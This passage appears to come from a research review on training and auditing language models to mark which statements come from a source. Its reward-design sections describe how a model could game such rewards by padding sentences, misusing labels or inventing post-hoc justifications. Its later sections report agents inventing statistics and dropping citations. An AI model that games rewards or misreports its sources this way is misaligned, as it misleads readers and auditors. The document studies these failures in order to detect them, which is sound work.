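| ClapNQ | 3.6% → 2.2% | 1.8 → 2.5 | 14.0% → 7.2% | 0.7 → 1.3 |
| ELI5 | 6.0% → 3.4% | 2.2 → 3.2 | 27.9% → 17.4% | 1.4 → 1.8 |
| ExpertQA | 6.2% → 3.7% | 2.3 → 3.4 | 27.3% → 19.9% | 1.2 → 1.8 |

Over all 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median error rate fell by 38% and the median number of supported authored sentences rose by 46%. In every combination, the model copied less, wrote fewer empty sentences and refused less often than before training.

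Some of this improvement follows from the design, because ASC rewards something very close to the number of supported authored sentences. Comparisons of whole answers are more independent of that reward and show a smaller gain. Two judge models rated ASC's answers about equal to the original models' answers. Human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12, with the rest tied.

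How far errors fell also depends on the evaluator. For Llama 3.1 8B on ELI5, the judge's error rate fell by 38%, while the share of sentences that human annotators found unsupported fell by about a quarter, from 33.2% to 24.8%. The judge counted a sentence as an error only when it was almost certain, so the low absolute rates for Qwen deserve even more caution. On ELI5, the judge rejected 3.4% of Qwen's authored sentences after training, while another checker rejected 21%.

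The copy test matches strings, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. Training doesn't seem to have encouraged such paraphrasing, since the models wrote fewer near-copies than before in 17 of the 20 combinations. ASC also gives no reward for declining, which is a more practical problem. The trained models answered most of the questions that the original models had rightly refused, and on those questions the judge usually preferred the refusal. Pham and colleagues also note that they tested models of at most nine billion parameters, and that all the methods depend on the same checker.

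### When copying is what the reader needs

In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) train models to copy more from the passages they are given. They had noticed that, among six models, those that copied more made fewer unsupported statements. They also argue that copied text is its own evidence, because a reader can find the same words in the source. Their main concern is medicine, where a patient may be unable to tell whether a paraphrase has changed the meaning.

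Their method prompts a model to build answers out of sentences from the passages, filters them for support, relevance, fluency and copying, and trains another model to prefer the answers that remain. It needed only 365 questions. Llama 3 8B reached 92.8% with this method, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method, on a test where the passages contradict common knowledge and the right answer is the one in the passage.

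Copying explains only part of such gains. For questions with known answers, the researchers added the correct answer to the end of the preferred response. When they skipped this step in a test on another dataset, accuracy often fell close to that of the untrained model. Leaving out the copied responses also lowered accuracy.

Copying helped most when the evidence was clear. On biomedical questions where experts had readily agreed on the answer, Llama 3 8B scored 75.5% when prompted to rely on the passages and 86.9% with copying. Where the experts had first disagreed, its score rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse with copying than with the prompt. Long and colleagues suggest that there may be no passage that settles these questions.

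Accurately copied sentences can also form a false statement when joined together. One of the prompting methods let the model write short transitions between copied sentences. With Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3, a judge model ranked this method worst at avoiding false connections between facts on all three datasets. A single added "therefore" can create an unsupported conclusion, yet it would barely change the score on a copy test.

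Copying is the better aim when the exact wording matters and the answer is in one place, as with a dosage instruction, a contract clause or a patient's listed allergies. It is a poor aim, and ASC is more suitable, when the answer has to combine several passages or explain them to someone who wouldn't understand the originals. A sparse source also leaves little to copy. For example, the whole entry on Anne Holt is eight words long.

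Plain support rewards probably do not serve readers who want quotations, although Pham and colleagues suggest they already do. In their own results, the same reward taught Llama 3.1 8B to write "A film was made." A developer who wants quotations would do better to ask for them explicitly and also reward relevance, as Long and colleagues do.

### What happens to an honest extrapolation

These rewards treat copying differently, but none increases when the model labels an addition. Suppose an answer has eight supported sentences and two additions labelled as not in the source, so its support rate is 0.8. Deleting the additions raises the rate to 1, while removing only the labels leaves it at 0.8.

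ASC would treat the additions no better. It would give a credit of 0 to both "I know from elsewhere that parishes had been ordered to keep registers since 1538" and "She left three children". The reward used by Chen and colleagues would count the first statement as true, but would give it the same credit without the words "I know from elsewhere". Wei and colleagues do reward labels, but GenProve has no label for an addition.

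Training can also discourage valid inferences from the source. Suppose the checker gives two restatements a probability of 0.9 each and gives "She had outlived her husband" only 0.6. If the labelled sentence about 1538 is the fourth in the group, the credits are 0.85, 0.85, 0.26 and 0, which average 0.49. The inference's credit is below average, so ASC makes the inference less likely. Because checkers often give inferences lower probabilities than restatements, training could gradually remove statements that readers would have found useful.

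Pham and colleagues did not measure inferences separately, so how often this happens under ASC is unknown. The method increased the number of supported authored sentences, some of which may be inferences.

### A reward for the right label

Wang and colleagues suggest training a model to answer firmly when it is confident, answer tentatively when it is less sure, and refuse when its confidence is low. That would reward honesty about certainty, whereas a reward for provenance labels would have to score how each statement relates to its source. The following scheme is a sketch with made-up numbers, and nobody seems to have tested one like it.

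| What the checks find | Labelled "in the source" | Labelled "inference" | Labelled "not in the source" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source says it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It follows from the source | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| It is true but needs other evidence | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Nobody can confirm or refute it | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| It is false and not in the source | −4 | −4 | −4 |

A label that claims too much support does more harm than one that claims too little, because it could stop a reader from checking. The penalty for false additions also determines how likely a statement must be to be right before the model should add it. Adding a labelled statement that has a probability *p* of being right raises the expected score when *p* − 4(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 0.8. A developer could raise the penalty for medicine and lower it for a historical reconstruction.

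An answer with six restatements, two inferences and two true additions scores 10 if everything is labelled correctly. Labelling everything as inference scores 0, and labelling everything as restatement or everything as addition scores 2. Deleting the inferences and additions scores 6, so the model does better by keeping them and labelling them correctly. This works only if the reward adds up the scores. If it averaged them, the full answer and the six restatements alone would both score 1.

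However, adding up scores rewards padding. A model could triple its score by splitting "Anne Holt, a widow, was buried on 3 March" into three sentences, or raise it by adding easy facts about parish registers. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses the same problem in rewards that count how many checklist points an answer covers. It adds a second objective that requires each unit of the answer to be necessary as well as correct. The label reward would need a similar test so that well-labelled but useless statements don't raise the score.

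The model could still overuse the inference label in borderline cases. Let *q* be the probability that the checks classify a statement as an inference instead of a restatement. The average reward is *q* for the label "inference" and (1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q* for "in the source". "Inference" has the higher average reward whenever *q* is above 1/3, so the model would choose it even for many statements that are probably restatements. A heavier penalty for overclaiming would make this worse, and readers might learn to ignore the label. Equal penalties for both mistakes would remove the bias, but would penalize the harmless mistake as much as the dangerous one.

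Labels that state a premise create another loophole, because any conclusion follows from some premise. The checks would have to test the premise as well as the reasoning.

ASC's comparison between sentences could also bring back the original problem. A restatement is almost certain to score 1, while an inference with a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring -1 averages 0.2. Such an inference still raises the total on average, but ASC would rank it below the restatements and make it less likely. Comparing inferences only with other inferences might prevent this, if the checks decide which sentences count as inferences. If the model's own labels decided, the model could use them to put a weak statement in whichever group had the lowest average.

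A model trained against one checker can learn to label statements as that checker would, including its mistakes. A model trained to label its additions could also stop doing so when a user doesn't ask for labels. A similar problem appeared when Wang and colleagues trained a model with an instruction to say "I don't know" in half of the training prompts. When they removed the instruction from the test prompts, the model no longer recognised any unanswerable questions.

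## How could an outsider check that the marks are honest?

A label describes how a sentence relates to a source, so it can be right or wrong whether or not the sentence is true. "Parishes had been ordered to keep registers since 1538" is true, but labelling it "in the source" would be wrong if the source is Anne Holt's burial entry. The label "not in the source" would be correct for "She left three children", even if that sentence is false. An audit should therefore score only the labels and leave the truth of the answer to other tests. Most of the audit needs only the labelled text and the sources, so a customer, a researcher or a regulator could do that part without access to the model's internals.

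### What each wrong label costs

With three labels, there are nine combinations of label and true status. The table gives the effect of each on a reader.

| True status | Labelled "in the source" | Labelled "inference" | Labelled "not in the source" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source says it | Correct | Reader looks for a reasoning step and finds the fact itself | Reader searches elsewhere for evidence already at hand |
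| It follows from the source | Reader doesn't know there is a step to check | Correct | Reader discounts a sound conclusion |
| Extrapolation | Reader has no reason to check | Reader thinks the source is enough to prove it | Correct |

Claiming too much support is worse than claiming too little, because it can stop a reader from checking. If a burial date that the source supports is marked as an inference, a reader who looks it up loses perhaps half a minute. A single accuracy figure would count the two mistakes equally, so an audit should report each combination of mark and actual support separately.

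### The audit, step by step

1. Draw sentences at random from each label separately, using ordinary requests that the developer did not choose. A plain random sample would contain few of the rarer labels.
2. Hide the labels. This includes wording such as "I infer from the fee", because people who see the model's verdict may simply agree with it. Keep the surrounding text so that "she" still refers to someone.
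3. Have two people relabel each sentence from the source alone, and a third settle their disagreements.
4. Count the errors under each label.
5. Run the model again with the source removed or altered, and see whether the labels change as they should.

A checker can do some of the relabelling, but it needs the source. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judge models without the source document scored at most 58.7% in balanced accuracy, while those with it scored at least 77.5%.

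Suppose a model has written 10,000 labelled sentences and the auditor samples 200 under each label. These numbers are invented:

| Model's label | Sentences with this label | The source says it | It follows from the source | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In the source" | 8,000 | 188 | 4 | 8 |
| "Inference" | 1,200 | 40 | 140 | 20 |
| "Not in the source" | 800 | 10 | 10 | 180 |

Of the 200 sentences labelled "in the source", 12 have the wrong label, which is 6%. Another sample would give a slightly different figure, so the auditor should also report an interval. For an error rate *p* in *n* sentences, the Wilson interval is

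[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. The Wilson formula also works when errors are very rare. If the auditor had found none in 200, the simpler textbook formula would give an interval of exactly zero, while Wilson's would still allow an error rate of up to 1.9%.

The calculation assumes that the sentences are independent, but a model that misreads a document may mislabel several sentences about it. If the 200 sentences came from 20 reports, ten from each, and errors within a report had a correlation of 0.1, the sample would be as informative as about 105 independent sentences. The interval would widen to about 2.8 to 12.3%. Sampling more reports, with fewer sentences from each, reduces this effect.

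A low error rate under one label can also hide a serious failure. Scaled up to all 10,000 sentences, the sample implies that the model labelled 320 extrapolations "in the source", 120 "inference" and 720 correctly. The model therefore presented the first two groups, 38% of its extrapolations, as supported, even though 94% of its "in the source" labels are right. That label is so common that even a small error rate produces many errors. The 38% is rough, since sampling error in the eight extrapolations alone could put it between about 28% and 51%.

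### Changing the source under the label

Relabelling shows whether a label is right for this source, but not whether the model would notice if the source were different. The auditor can find out by editing the register:

- If the day changes from 3 to 8 March, the model should write "8 March" and keep the label "in the source".
- If the word "widow" disappears, so should the inference that she had outlived her husband.
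- If someone adds a line about the 1538 order, the label on that statement should change from "not in the source" to "in the source".
- If the burial entry is missing, the statement about 1538 should keep its label.

An auditor can edit the source so that it no longer contains the date "3 March", then run the model again. If the model still writes "3 March" and labels it "in the source", it has not based the label on the source text. The auditor should also rerun the model on the unedited input, since some labels will change by chance.

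Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, build a removal test into a question-answering system that keeps a record of its evidence. For each question, the record covers whether the answer is right, whether the cited documents are the ones the benchmark lists as necessary, and how much the output changes when each of ten retrieved documents is missing. The change score is

0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the set of citations

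A cited document gets the verdict "used" if its score is high and "hallucinated citation" if its score is low. An uncited document gets "uncited-influential" for a high score and "low-influence" for a low one. These verdicts would show a reader where the citations and the removal test disagree.

In a test of the first two parts on 7,405 questions, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered 53.5% correctly, and its citations had an average F1 score of 71.6%. This score compares only document titles, so it doesn't show that the cited passages support the answer. The run did not include the removal test because that test takes eleven passes per question.

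The paper reports removal results for only one question, whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited the two right documents, but the removal test classed one of them as a hallucinated citation and seven uncited documents as influential. Faizan and Alharthi conclude that a list of citations can look clean and still leave out what shaped the answer.

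The example is weak evidence for that. The cutoff between high and low is normally the median of the ten scores, so a document can fall below it just because the others scored higher. The average score was 0.97 out of 1. If that average covers all ten documents, even the lowest score was at least about 0.65, so removing the "hallucinated" source also changed most of the output. The model may have reworded its answer whenever any document was missing. Replacing a document with unrelated text of the same length would help test this. ProvenAI is a useful design for an evidence record, but its influence ratings are essentially untested.

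### When a guess passes from one agent to another

An audit is harder when several agents work on a report, because the agent that writes it may see only another agent's notes. Suppose one agent reads the register and raises the possibility that two shillings was a low fee, but writes only "low burial fee" in its notes. The writing agent turns this into "Anne Holt, a poor widow". It has stayed fairly close to its input, but the first agent had already left out the doubt.

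In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how uncertainty gets lost when one agent passes its work to another. A search query, a database field or a short note records what the first agent decided but not how close the decision was, so the next agent can't tell a near-tie from a firm conclusion. In their experiments, passing on a signal of uncertainty reduced overconfidence in every model they tested. They would prefer to send part of the first agent's internal state, because it preserves more detail than words or a single confidence score. An outsider couldn't read such a signal, so an audit would still need a written label in the notes.

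*Who is the Agent to Blame?* offers a way to find where an error began. It tests each agent's sentences against that agent's own input instead of the original web pages. A judge model looks for passages in the input that support the sentence and then assigns one of five verdicts:

- **Hallucination:** the input doesn't fully support the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the input supports it, but only with the help of passages that had no citation.
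- **Uncited output:** cited passages support it, but the agent dropped the citations.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some of the necessary citations but not all.
- **Correct:** none of these problems applies.

In one case of insufficient citations, an agent wrote that PwC's $1 billion investment in AI was roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The cited press release gives the investment but not the percentage, which came from documents the agent did not cite. A reader would assume the citation covered both figures.

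To trace an error in the final report, the method first checks the agent that wrote the sentence containing it. If that agent made no mistake, the method checks the agents that supplied the supporting passages, and so on until it finds a mistake or reaches a web page. The researchers applied this to three open-source deep research systems on 20 questions. In each system, an agent called the orchestrator assembles the final report. The table gives results for the main agents.

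| System | Agent | Its sentences with a mistake | Final-report errors traced to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |

The last column probably overstates how often errors start with the orchestrators, because the search works backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds. If AI-Q's researcher invented a fact and the orchestrator then lost the fact's citation, only the orchestrator would count as the origin. The researcher's error rate of 70.8% suggests this could happen often.

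The kind of error differed between systems. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, 11% in MS-Agent's and 95% in TrajectoryKit's. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real page. TrajectoryKit runs entirely on a small model, which may explain the difference, but the study did not test the same system with different models.

To check the method, graduate students labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q, with two annotators for each sentence and a third to settle disagreements. The two agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.71. The method matched the final human label for 76% of the sentences and picked the same supporting passages for 75% of the sentences where that comparison applied. The Wilson interval for the 76% is about 63 to 86%. The method is accurate enough to show a developer which agent needs work, but not to settle who was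 responsible for a particular sentence.

The results also suggest that giving agents raw extracts could reduce mistakes. Agents that copied or summarised a single page made far fewer mistakes than those that combined several. When the researchers gave AI-Q's orchestrator the raw extracts instead of another agent's notes, the share of supported claims rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. Report quality hardly changed. The gain in supported claims could be due to chance, because both figures have a 95% margin of error of about eight points, but it fits the idea that agents can lose track of a source each time they rewrite the material.

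An earlier method, *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), also works backwards from the final text, but it can keep going after an apparent failure in case it has overlooked some evidence. On summaries of books, stopping after one failure caught 86.5% of the unsupported claims, but only 44.1% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. Stopping after three consecutive failures caught 70.8%, and 75.6% of the flags were right. Stopping after one failure suits an auditor who will have people review every flag. People labelled only the final claims, so the results can't confirm that VeriTrail finds the stage where an error began.

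Both methods need a log of what every agent read and wrote. An outsider can get one by running an open-source system, but for a commercial product the company would have to supply it. Without the log, an outsider can still find a wrong label in the final report but can't tell which agent caused it.

### A proposal for checking every claim

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that research agents should produce the necessary record as they work. They propose a graph that links sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims. Each link has a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and each reasoning step is marked as deduction, induction or synthesis. Four measures then describe how easy the report is to audit:

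- Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations whose source supports the claim strongly enough to pass a set threshold.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report mentions.
- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a model can label every sentence correctly and still omit evidence against its conclusion. A label audit would miss that omission, but measuring contradiction transparency could reveal it. However, someone must first find all the conflicts in the sources, which could take longer than checking the report's claims.

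Rasheed and colleagues call an agent auditable if checking its claims takes much less effort than producing them. This standard gets harder to meet as agents get faster, because a report that took three minutes to write would have to take even less time to check. A more practical standard would compare the effort of checking a claim with the effort a person needs to research it from scratch.

They also argue that ordinary logs are not enough, because a log records which pages an agent opened and which programs it ran, but not why it took a result as evidence for a claim. That is a fair point, but a model that writes its own graph can invent a reason afterwards, so an auditor would have to sample the graph's links and test them just like the labels.

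No evidence from a real system supports this yet. The paper illustrates its measures with an invented report of three claims. The report scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for contradiction transparency without a graph, and 1 on all three with a graph. The example gives no figure for audit effort, the measure that matters most to a reader.

### What an audit cannot settle

Annotators will still disagree about some inferences, however carefully they relabel them. Wei and colleagues warn that annotators' own judgement can bias the label "inference" in particular, and that this bias can affect both training and testing. Forcing a majority verdict would hide the disagreement. A label audit could instead use an "inconclusive" verdict, as VeriTrail does for claims where the source is ambiguous or conflicting. If 20 of 200 inference labels are clearly wrong and annotators can't agree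 on another 20, the audit should report an error rate between 10% and 20%.

Sources can also be private, paywalled or gone. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) counts unverifiable citations separately from fabricated ones. Legal citations were unverifiable nearly a hundred times as often as academic ones, so the low rate of fabrication in law partly reflects missing evidence. Counting all the unverifiable citations as fabricated did not change the conclusion of the study's combined analysis. A label audit can likewise report two error rates, one that counts every uncheckable label as correct and one that counts them all as wrong. If the sources for 20 of 200 labels won't open and 12 of the other 180 labels are wrong, the error rate is between 6% and 16%. Saving a copy of each page when the model reads it would avoid much of the problem, though outsiders still couldn't see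 private documents.

Using several checkers doesn't solve the problem of a checker that makes the same mistakes as the model. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judge models err on the same examples. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judge set-ups built from five open models had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. These judges chose the better of two answers instead of checking support, so the figures for labels may differ.

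Choosing a checker from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as those from the same company. Combining leading models with weaker open ones gave more independent evidence. Hossain and colleagues also recommend measuring the checkers' accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of examples with trusted labels.

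Such a set also lets the auditor correct an error rate measured with a checker, using the same formula that corrects a support rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval to that correction, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the checker is weak. When errors are rare, the result is unstable even with a fairly good checker. Suppose a checker accepts 94% of the sentences labelled "in the source", and is known to accept 20% of unsupported sentences. If it accepts 95% of supported sentences, the corrected error rate is 1.3%, but if it accepts 97%, the rate is 3.9%. A few hundred trusted examples can't reliably distinguish 95% from 97%, so people should relabel the "in the source" sample themselves.
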